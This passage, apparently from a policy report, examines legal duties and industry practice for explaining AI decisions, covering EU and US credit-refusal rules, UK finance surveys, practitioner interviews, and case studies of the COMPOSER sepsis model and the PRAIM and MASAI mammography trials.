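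That GDPR right is in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means for credit scoring in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the check had reached its result.

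The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have led to a different result could be sufficient, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Shapley values cannot in general give this information, so a lender that relies on them alone may not meet the court's standard.

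Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. If Dun & Bradstreet believed that an explanation would reveal one, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", companies also have a reason to keep old versions of their models.

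The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rule may therefore still cover a bank whose loan officers make the final decision but refuse almost everyone with a poor score.

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have also had a more direct route to an explanation. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to ensure that consumers can request a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks, and can ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply even when a loan officer takes part in the decision, because the assessment need not be fully automated. The directive covers most consumer loans up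 to €100,000 but generally not mortgages. For the loans it covers, it will probably be more useful than Article 86.

### Specific reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. This duty applies whether a scorecard, a neural network or a person made the decision.

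The most important rules for reason codes are in the regulation's official commentary. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain the connection. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It can use another method if the results are substantially similar. The baseline problem arises here too, because the two permitted baselines can rank the reasons differently. The commentary was written with scorecards in mind, so a lender that uses SHAP needs to check that its rankings come close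 to those of an accepted method.

The commentary also covers applications that the bank refers to a senior officer. If the score alone does not decide an application and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. The letter for record 48,213 would have to include a factor from the score, such as missed payments, and the officer's reason, unconfirmed income. Software that builds the letter only from Shapley values would omit the officer's reason.

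The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on its sample form when the model had used a different one. In one of the circular's examples, a model rejects an applicant because of their profession. Giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender considered profession a sign of future earnings.

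The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no duties of their own, and much of the 2023 text quotes the Act, Regulation B and the commentary, which all remained. Lenders lost the regulator's examples, including the one about profession, and its statement that complexity is no excuse, but Regulation B still has no exemption for lenders that do not understand their own models.

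Regulation B also requires a lender to keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That is over four times the AI Act's minimum, and unlike the AI Act's logs, these records are designed to cover individual decisions. But the rule does not list the model version among the records to keep. Applicants also generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes everything after 25 months may be unable to defend itself.

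### Guidance for American banks

The quality of the reasons in a refusal letter depends on the model behind them. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other federal bank regulators, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

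SR 26-2 recommends that banks have independent experts challenge a model, compare its outputs with later outcomes, and watch for changes in customers or markets that make it less accurate. For models whose theory is hard to assess, it suggests measures of interpretability or comparison with other models. It also recommends an inventory of models and adequate documentation, but not a record of each decision.

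SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and it states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. A bank that never compared its predicted defaults with actual ones would probably not face criticism for that alone, but supervisors could act if bad predictions led to dangerous losses.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are novel and rapidly evolving. It covers the bank's credit model but not the language model that reads applicants' employment contracts, although an error by either could lead to the same wrongful refusal. The bank must work out suitable controls for the language model from its own general risk management. Regulation B applies to both models, so if the language model's reading of a contract was a principal reason for the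 refusal, the letter must include that reason.

### Recorders in cars and information with medical AI

The AI Act largely leaves cars to the EU's rules for approving new types of vehicle, so Article 12 does not apply to them directly. UN Regulation No. 157, which applies in the EU and many other countries, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date and time and, for some events, the reason, such as the driver taking hold of the steering wheel. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, roughly six months of use, and resist manipulation.

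These entries help establish whether the person or the car was driving, but they contain little about what the car perceived. EU law separately requires all new cars to have event data recorders, which store values such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. American federal rules set standards for such recorders but do not require manufacturers to install them.

California's law on autonomous vehicles comes closer to what an investigator needs. The car must save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can alter, and the data must remain available for three years. This is near the lower levels of the scale for accident investigators that Winfield and colleagues describe. An investigator could see a pedestrian in the sensor data but might not find out why the software did not brake.

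Rules for medical AI focus on what clinicians are told about a device before they use it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions for use and makes manufacturers of diagnostic and measuring devices state the limits of their accuracy. From August 2028, the AI Act will add its own requirements for logs and instructions to many of these devices, unless the European Commission finds that medical law already offers equal protection and limits the overlapping requirements.

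American law does not always require explanations, but it gives developers a reason to provide them. Software that recommends a treatment or diagnosis to a health professional can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so adding heat maps would not exempt an X-ray tool like the one Jabbour and colleagues tested. A 2024 rule by the US health department gave users of certified health-record software access to information about its predictive tools, including their training data and test results. In December 2025 the department proposed to remove that requirement.

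### What the law asks about uncertainty

The AI Act requires accuracy information about the system as a whole. Articles 13 and 15 require the instructions for use to state the accuracy that deployers can expect and the circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups. A credit model's provider could meet these requirements with a table in the manual, and a loan officer would still see a 50% estimate on the screen with no indication of its uncertainty.

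Article 14 comes nearest to requiring more. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and decide not to use it in a particular case. A confidence figure would naturally support that decision, but a provider could also point to training, a warning or an explanation. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation alone may not be enough.

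Regulation B, Article 86 and the ruling in C-203/22 concern reasons and procedures, and none of them requires the lender to state how likely its score is to be wrong. The 2011 guidance for American banks named the confidence interval around a model's estimate as one way to express its uncertainty, while SR 26-2 refers more generally to a model's reliability and limitations. The draft logging standard would have systems record unusual inputs and drift, which are signs of uncertainty, but logging them does not warn the officer before the decision.

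A good argument against requiring a figure for each person is that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for a particular applicant without assumptions about the data, so a law that demanded this guarantee would invite false precision. A legislator could instead require something achievable, such as that displayed probabilities be calibrated on recent local cases and that the operator publish the results by group.

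EU banking law shows that rules can require institutions to account for uncertainty in their estimates. Some banks may use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold. Article 179 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires those banks to add a safety margin based on the expected range of error, with a larger margin where the data or methods are weaker. The margin applies to estimates for whole classes of borrowers and protects the bank against insolvency. The bank has no comparable duty to tell its loan officer how uncertain an individual applicant's estimate is.

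## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

The law sets out a lender's duties to applicants it refuses. Researchers and regulators have mostly relied on surveys and interviews to find out what lenders and other organisations do in practice with explanations, confidence estimates and records.

### Explanations made for engineers

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of how organisations use explanations in deployed systems. They found that explanations of single decisions went mostly to the engineers who had built the model and wanted to check it before release. Of the eight uses they list, five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

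The lender in the loan example judged its explanations by whether the shares add up to the total, which Shapley values always do. This check can catch a faulty calculation, but it doesn't show whether the officer understood the explanation or made a better decision with it.

Organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations from customers. Some explanations took too long to compute, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and an explanation could leak private training data. Explanations also often conflicted with what experts in the field believed. The organisations generally assumed that the experts were right, and some had an expert review explanations before users saw them. This spares users some confusing reasons, but it can also hide explanations in the cases where they could help most. If a bank shows its officers only the explanations that its credit experts find sensible,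 the officers will not see when the model refused someone for a strange reason.

Fiddler Labs, which sells tools for explaining and monitoring models, interviewed about twenty data scientists whose teams had no such tools. The data scientists hoped that explanations would help them find errors, notice when incoming data had changed and pass internal audits. One company wanted to show customers the reasons for its underwriting decisions. These answers describe hopes rather than experience, and Fiddler Labs had a commercial interest in them.

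### Firms that have a tool

Explanation tools later became common in British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used Shapley values. Over half used three or more methods.

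Yet 46% of the firms that used AI, or planned to within three years, said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. The two percentages conflict less than they seem to because they refer to different groups. About 88 firms used AI, including about 17 with no explanation method, and another 12 only planned to use it. Even if all 29 firms that had no explanation method or did not yet use AI were among the roughly 46 with partial understanding, about 17 firms had explanation tools and still only partly understood their AI. The Bank of England attributes partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies.

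The 81% is a share of firms. Large international banks had a median of 49 uses of AI each, and a bank that ran SHAP on one of them would count the same as a bank that ran it on all 49. The figure also doesn't show whether banks run the software on every application or only once a year when they review the model. The firms were also describing themselves to their own regulators, which gave them a reason to appear well run. The survey is good evidence that most of these firms had explanation tools, but it doesn't establish that they routinely used them on individual decisions.

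The two regulators published their next survey in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) and Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) report its main results. A "high-materiality" system is one that a firm rates as having a large impact.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey |
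| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Firms' understanding of their AI | 34% complete, 46% partial | Deep knowledge of in-house systems 77%, of third-party systems 24% |

The regulators warned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between the years, and the questions about understanding also differ. These problems do not affect the gap between 77% and 24%, which comes from a single survey. For third-party systems, 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Wraight adds that 54% had difficulty applying the usual principles of model risk management to suppliers' models.

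A bank that buys its credit model could compute Shapley values itself with KernelSHAP, but this takes many model runs, and the supplier may charge for each one. The loan officer will probably see whatever explanation the supplier includes.

### What staff can use

Staff who have the software can't always use what it produces. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty people who had worked with AI in finance, most of them in Europe. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to justify the ranking. Participants tended to require accuracy and compliance before considering anything else. Ease of understanding then largely determined whether colleagues would use a system that met both requirements.

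One participant showed SHAP plots for a credit-scoring model to the bank's business team. "The business would not understand it", the participant said, because the team was used to regression coefficients, which give each input one fixed weight. The participant ended up sorting the inputs by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a more complex effect on the score. These categories describe how the model treats an input in general, so a loan officer deciding on one applicant would still need a readable account of how much each input contributed to that applicant's score.

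Another participant used a language model to turn Shapley values into plain sentences, and a third stressed that such output needs constant manual checking. This adds a second model, which can write a fluent sentence that misstates the Shapley values. The prewritten phrases of ordinary reason codes are safer for a refusal letter.

How fast an explanation has to be depends on the job. Developers were content to run calculations overnight, and investigators of financial crime had one to three days to clear a case, but an hour would be far too long for customer service staff. Even the strictest of these limits probably leaves plenty of time for TreeSHAP. Speed and computing requirements are more serious obstacles for large models, for which one participant described finding a counterfactual as "a very expensive search".

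People who work with text models report more trouble. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, about a third of whom were academics. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. One said these methods helped show why a model was accepting or rejecting insurance claims. But eleven considered the methods they used insufficient for their goals. They mentioned slow calculations, poorly maintained software and clients who could not follow the results. They also had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and they found the usual methods infeasible for large language models.

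Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed fifteen, which is too few for the share of dissatisfied users to mean much. Those who agreed to talk may also have had stronger opinions than the rest. But the study recruited only people with experience of explaining language models, so inexperience probably didn't cause the complaints.

### What people believe the rules allow

The finance staff wanted explanations in large part because of regulation. One participant in Evite and colleagues' study said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". Another, who worked in a more lightly regulated market in Asia, rarely heard questions about how a model worked.

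Two participants said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. The European Central Bank's written position is less strict. Its revised guide to internal models, from July 2025, describes how banks can use machine learning in the models that determine their capital requirements. The participants may have been describing what supervisors accept in practice, or their own banks' cautious reading of the rules. Interviews can't show which is true, but a bank will avoid black-box models if its staff believe they are banned.

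Executives seem more willing to give up transparency. FT Longitude, a research firm, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in mid-2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, and only 18% said their bank had fully working governance processes for its AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, sponsored the survey. Executives who would consider less transparent AI might not adopt it, and some may have been thinking of fraud detection rather than loan refusals. Still, the result fits the interviews, in which staff valued accuracy over ease of understanding.

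### Generative AI and a different meaning of "explained"

The 2024 figure of 64% of firms using Shapley values may not reflect practice in 2026, because the types of model in use have changed. Gradient boosting, which usually combines many decision trees and therefore suits TreeSHAP, was the most common model type in the 2024 British survey, at 32% of reported uses. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%. By 2026, DIGIT reports, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems. The categories are not identical, but the shift is clearly towards models for which Dhaini's interviewees had no workable method.

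The Bank of England and the FCA run the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum where banks, insurers and technology suppliers discuss such problems. One of its working groups covers explaining generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that one member suggested in February that tracking a language model's reasoning could help developers see how its decisions had evolved. The hint experiments described earlier are a reason for caution, since written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

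By June, the group had settled on a definition based on outcomes. According to the Bank of England's minutes of the June meeting, it focuses on how decisions come about and whether systems behave as intended. The group's example, a quality assurance system, relied on human review, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and auditable documentation of decisions. Members wanted firms to test the whole system as well as its parts, because suppliers can update the parts independently. These are members' views and do not indicate the regulators' future policy.

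The main attraction of this definition is that a bank can meet it for a language model. It suits a supervisor who wants to know whether the system works. It is much less useful to a refused applicant, who can learn that the bank tested the system thoroughly and still not know why it refused the loan. In February, another member had raised the difference between explaining a system and explaining one decision. Under Regulation B or Article 86, a lender that adopted only the outcomes-based definition would still have to explain the individual decision to the applicant.

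The approach also depends heavily on human review, which the consortium's own members doubted. In February, they said that keeping a person involved may become harder as firms adopt agents and use AI to deal with customers. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms would need to monitor a system's components in real time rather than just its outputs.

Teams that run agents currently rely on people to check the work. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a late-2025 study led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, combined 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners that covered 86 deployed systems. It found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and 68% let the agent take at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Research on agents puts more emphasis on automatic tests and on records that allow exact replay, while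 the teams mostly kept the agent's task short enough for someone to check.

British financial firms are similarly cautious. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Both findings describe deployed agents. They do not show how many projects firms abandoned because nobody could check the results, or how carefully the people in charge review each step.

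### Reports on uncertainty and records

In the 2024 survey, 88% of firms using AI monitored accuracy or related measures, and 72% monitored robustness and stability. One of Evite's participants described quarterly checks of a model's errors, meant to catch problems such as a drop in incoming data. These measures all cover many cases at once, so a loan officer can't learn from them how reliable the score is for a particular applicant.

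Many firms lack even this overall monitoring. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that an FCA paper from the same month found monitoring gaps, weak oversight and unclear accountability. Without ongoing monitoring, up to half of the surveyed firms may have no sound basis for showing confidence figures to their staff.

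The interviews describe good record-keeping practice but give no numbers. A consultant who certifies AI systems told Evite and colleagues that the audit trail should become more thorough as a system becomes more autonomous and its risks grow. The consultant also tries to keep the trail readable. The last step might read "no, because your balance is too low", with more technical entries further back for developers and auditors. Another working group in the consortium proposed that firms work out the minimum evidence they need to diagnose a failure, and have controls ready to contain it.

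Suppliers can undermine such plans. Consortium members said in February that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms have limited insight into the changes. A bank that buys its model may therefore be unable to record the model's version correctly, however good its logging software is.

A survey could measure record-keeping more directly by asking firms to retrieve records rather than describe their policies. Regulators could have each firm draw fifty decisions at random from the previous year and report how many had retrievable records of the inputs, the model version, the explanation and the reviewer's name. Firms would still be reporting on themselves, but a supervisor could check their answers by asking to see five of the files.

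## Credit, medical and weather systems in use

An American lender's file on a refused applicant shows a supervisor the end of a process that usually starts at another company. Much of what the software computes during that process never reaches the applicant.

### A refused application, from score to file

The lender's software first requests the applicant's record and a general credit score from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's borrowing. FICO and VantageScore design the best-known American scores. FICO's score ranks people by their risk of falling at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. The bureau also sends a few reason codes for the factors that lowered the score most, such as a serious missed payment or card balances close to their limits.

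The lender's own model then combines the score with details from the application, such as income and existing debts. If the estimated risk is above the lender's limit, software ranks the inputs and matches each to a prepared phrase. This matching can change the reasons. Suppose the debt ratio added 12 percentage points to the risk, the number of late payments 10, and the time since the last late payment 8. Ranked separately, the debt ratio comes first. If the two late-payment inputs share a phrase and the software adds their points, payment history comes first with 18. An auditor checking the letter therefore needs the table of phrases as well as the model.

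A letter refusing credit may contain two lists of reasons. Regulation B requires the lender to give its own reasons for the refusal. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must also state the score, its range, the main factors that lowered it and who supplied it. An applicant might read that high card balances lowered the score and that the lender refused the loan because it could not confirm their income. The letter must also explain that the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the credit report and can dispute any errors in it.

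The lender then files the records that Regulation B requires. It can decide whether to add the shares, the baseline and the table of phrases, which a reviewer would need in order to understand how the software chose the reasons.

### What score makers and lenders document

On a traditional credit scorecard, software can rank the reasons for a low score by how many points the applicant lost from the maximum for each factor. If an applicant gets 35 of 80 points for payment history and 40 of 100 for account age, the losses are 45 and 60, so account age comes first. But if the average applicant gets 75 points for payment history and 45 for account age, this applicant is 40 points below average on payment history and only 5 below on account age. Ranking by points lost from the maximum will tend to give young borrowers account age as the first reason, whatever else is in their files, which is unhelpful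 to them.

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sells NeuroDecision, a constrained neural network for credit scoring. The company's patents describe a network in which the score can only rise, or only fall, as a given input increases, as in the constrained loan model suggested earlier.

In a 2022 paper, Vijayan Nair, Agus Sudjianto and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo presented a Shapley method designed for refusal letters. It compares the refused applicant with a single reference applicant, rather than averaging over thousands of others, and only needs to run the model on mixtures of the two applications. If inputs interact only in pairs, the method splits each joint effect equally between the two inputs, so even a model with many inputs is quick to explain. They also recommend models in which the predicted risk moves in one direction, without sudden jumps,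 as an input increases. Zest AI, which builds lending models for banks and credit unions, published a variant of integrated gradients in 2019 for models that combine decision trees with neural networks.

In their literature review, Evite and colleagues describe SHAP and similar methods as standard wherever financial firms use non-linear models. They add that scorecards and other simple models remain common in regulated credit because they are easy to audit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise international guidance for insurers, which suggests that a firm could use complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. A lender could do the same by using a complex model to discover, for example, that debt matters more after missed payments, then adding that combination to its scorecard.

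None of these documents shows how often Shapley values determine the reasons in actual letters. They show only that Shapley-type reasons and constrained neural networks are available to lenders. Reason codes in general are in routine use, because American lenders have had to give reasons for decades and the credit bureaus deliver codes with their scores.

Outsiders can check parts of the process. Applicants can compare a refusal letter with their credit reports. Researchers can test whether scores predict missed payments, using data published by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders. The data cover millions of loans and include each borrower's score at the start and later payments, but they cover only approved mortgages and contain no refusal reasons.

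The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax carried out the closest outside review of a machine-learning lender, under an agreement between the online lender Upstart and two advocacy groups. The firm examined Upstart's model and published four reports between 2021 and 2024. The reports focused on racial disparities and whether a less discriminatory model was available, not on whether Upstart's refusal letters gave the right reasons. Checking those reasons requires the model, the applicant's data and the letter, and usually only the lender, its supervisor or a court can get all three.

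Credit scoring also has an old, simple rule for unfamiliar cases. FICO scores a person only if their credit record has an account at least six months old and some activity in the past six months. This avoids a guess based on almost no data, but one lender may ask a loan officer to review an applicant without a score, while another may automatically reject them.

### Sepsis scores withheld in San Diego

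Hospitals also have to decide what to do when a model declines to answer. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs early treatment, but warning systems for it produce many false alarms. COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis within the next four hours.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that first compares a patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data do not resemble either group closely enough, conformal prediction marks the case "indeterminate" and the model gives no risk score. This is similar to the empty prediction set in the loan example. A case may be indeterminate because of a typing error, too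 many missing measurements or a combination of results new to the model.

Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested the sepsis model on records of 515,720 patients from two American health systems. It withheld about 20% of its hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. Among patients with sepsis, a median of about 1% had every prediction withheld during the period when a warning would have helped.

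In the second system's emergency department, COMPOSER produced 0.038 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.172 for an ordinary neural network. In a unit with 20 patients, that is roughly one false alarm every 80 minutes instead of one every 17. However, the share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same, at 13.4% for COMPOSER and 13.0% for the ordinary network. Both models caught 80% of cases, so such a large fall in false alarms should have raised that share much more, unless the two measures count alarms differently. The ordinary network also lacked other parts of COMPOSER, so the fall cannot be attributed to withheld scores alone.

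COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient with a high score, an alert shows the model's main reasons. The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way or that they will notify a doctor immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in more than half of cases and closed 5.9% of alerts without a reply.

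The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER was launched with 1,152 from the 145 days after. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model that adjusted for factors such as age, illness and season estimated that the share would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, with a 95% interval from 9.8% to 13.0%. The reported benefit is the difference between 11.4% and 9.5%, or about 22 lives in five months.

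More than half of that benefit comes from the predicted rise. A rise is plausible because the later period ran from December to April, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But an error of one percentage point in the prediction would halve the effect. The study also has no direct comparison, since no emergency department went without the alert during the same months. Staff had spent six months preparing, which may have made them more watchful for sepsis. Deaths fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other.

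The study's design can't separate the effect of withholding scores or displaying reasons from the effect of the alert itself. Boussina and colleagues found that patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses notified a doctor, but nurses probably did so for the patients who looked sickest. The study also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

Withholding a score can leave nurses unaware that the model could not assess a patient, a problem the death rate does not measure. The study describes an alert for high scores but none for indeterminate cases, so the screen may look the same for a patient scored as low-risk and one with no score. Shashikumar and colleagues had warned that it was unclear how staff should treat these two groups differently, and suggested separate categories that could, for example, prompt more blood tests. A hospital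 that buys such a system should at least make sure staff can see when a score is missing.

The monitoring is more thorough than in most published examples. A dashboard compares the median of every input with its expected range, and the team checks biweekly what share of cases the model catches and what share of its alarms are right. A plan agreed in advance requires retraining if either share falls below a set limit. No retraining had been needed when the study appeared. Healthcare Brew's *How UC San Diego Health used AI to reduce its sepsis mortality* (2024) reported that the health system was expanding COMPOSER. Withholding scores is therefore in routine use, though the published evidence comes from a single health system. The developers have since combined the model with a language model that reads clinical notes, as they describe in *COMPOSER-LLM*.

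### Mammograms that get more or less human reading

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently. Most scans are normal and radiologists are scarce, so programmes have begun to use AI scores to allocate the radiologists' time. This is a form of selective prediction in which people still see every scan.

The German study PRAIM tested a commercial system from the Berlin company Vara at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the system's two thresholds in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The system tags scans with very low scores as normal. If a radiologist finishes reading one of the 1.5% of scans with very high scores and finds nothing suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the area of concern and prompts a second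 look. The remaining scans, about 40%, get no label.

The alert comes after the radiologist's own judgement, so it cannot influence the first reading. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal in the AI group. The tag did change how long they looked, with a median of 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds for unlabelled ones.

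The study included 461,818 women. After adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and the worklist displayed the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read the normal scans in the AI viewer and then switched to older software with better tools for difficult cases, so the harder scans ended up in the comparison group.

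Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis. They gave most weight to scans that had a similar chance of landing in either group, given which radiologists read them and how the AI tagged them. Before the adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. The adjustment enlarged the gain in detection and turned a clear increase in recalls into a small decrease. The team tested its method on simulated data and with a placebo analysis, which found an effect close to zero where none should exist, but the results still depend more on the adjustment than they would in a randomised trial. Vara employees were among the paper's co-authors.

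Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, with suspicious areas marked for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports earlier results from the trial, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and required 44.2% fewer readings. That reduction implies that about one in nine scans had a second reading, if every scan had at least one.

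Fewer readings could mean more missed cancers, which appear later as interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but did not show a decrease. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000, with an interval from an increase of 0.28 to a reduction of 0.70. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", but chance could easily explain the difference, which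 was 82 cases against 93.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. It improved mostly because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening round, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would raise sensitivity without benefiting anyone. The trial cannot show how many belong to each group because it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The same uncertainty applies to PRAIM, where much of the gain came from early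 growths confined to the milk ducts, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. PRAIM's data on interval cancers need two to three years of follow-up.

The effect of the routing rule also depends on the software version. MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that installs the update and keeps the same rule changes which women get a second reader. This is probably an improvement, but MASAI did not test that combination. In PRAIM, Vara updated its AI models three times during the study. The screening record, like the loan record, therefore needs to include the software version.

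How a programme uses the score matters as much as the score itself. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude from a review of trials and other studies that triage roughly halves radiologists' workload, while replacing the second reader with AI may just move work to the meetings that settle disagreements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two versions of triage in a British programme and found that one cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that double reading had found, while the other cut it by 37% and missed none.

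Radiologists at the German sites used AI-supported reading for 260,739 women as part of their ordinary work. Lund University quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, but gives no usage figures. England is at the pilot stage. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 23 November that the £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

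### What device makers disclose

COMPOSER and the two mammography systems are unusually well documented. For most medical AI devices, a hospital has to start with the summary the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes when it authorises the device. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 of these summaries from 2021 to 2025 for signs of trustworthy AI. They found no relevant evidence in 586 and analysed the other 519.

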